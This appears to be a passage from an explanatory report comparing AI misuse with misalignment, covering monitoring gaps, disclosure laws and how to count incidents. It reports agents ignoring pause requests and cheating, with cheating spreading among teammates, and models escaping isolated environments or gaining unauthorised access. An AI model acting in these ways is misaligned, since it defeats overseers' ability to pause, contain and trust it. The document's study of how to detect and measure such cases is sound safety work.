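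Events at OpenAI suggest that the reassurance depends on monitoring as much as on the model's skill, because an agent doesn't need much stealth when nobody is reading its transcripts. The agents there were clumsy. They got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, yet OpenAI took 11 days from the day they rebuilt the message board to notice that something was wrong. Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days before OpenAI noticed.

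Vaid's experiments give the spread argument mixed support. Agents adopted a teammate's cheating, and within one conversation they carried it to a new problem. But written notes alone passed on little of the habit. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. Redwood Research worries most about an agent that recruits others to a lasting goal of its own, and neither the experiments nor the July transcripts contain such a case.

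Redwood Research wants developers to treat spread after release as a separate danger and to discuss whether a model's aims stay stable in use. A developer could test for stability by repeating its alignment tests on agents that have worked together for weeks.

### Cases caught and tests staged

Misuse figures mostly count people whom a developer has caught. Anthropic banned 832 accounts, but nobody knows how many attackers it missed, so this count has no denominator. Vaid reports totals as well, such as 59 cheats among 172 agents, but the experimenter chose the tasks and built in the temptation. A ratio between these two kinds of figure would therefore be meaningless.

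Real cases of misalignment are discovered differently from misuse. A developer looks for hostile customers in its own traffic, but if an agent goes wrong inside a customer's company, the customer may be the only one to notice and may take it for an ordinary fault. Outsiders depend on disclosure to learn of cases inside AI companies. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been "happening for a while" at the company. The day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down a model in internal use after the model got out of its isolated environment. Anthropic reported in April that an internal copy of Mythos had gained unauthorised access.

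Current disclosure laws would not cover most of the recorded misuse. Booth reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require disclosure only when an incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. The Hugging Face attack fell far below these thresholds.

It is also unclear how to count the July attack. It could be one incident, since the agents shared a message board and a method, or 700, since that many agents joined. Anthropic's records have a milder version of this problem, because one group may hold many accounts. Counting victims would be fairer but would leave out harm that stayed within the company.

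A developer could compare the rates of misuse and misalignment by drawing a random sample of its own agents' work, reading all of it closely, and recording each harmful act and whether a person or the model initiated it. If a sample of a million tasks contained 30 serious cases of misuse and three of misalignment, the true average for misalignment could still be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9 per million because of chance, so even a sample this large would give only a rough ratio. The sample would also have to include internal tests and contractors' conversations, because OpenAI and Anthropic found their gaps there in 2026.
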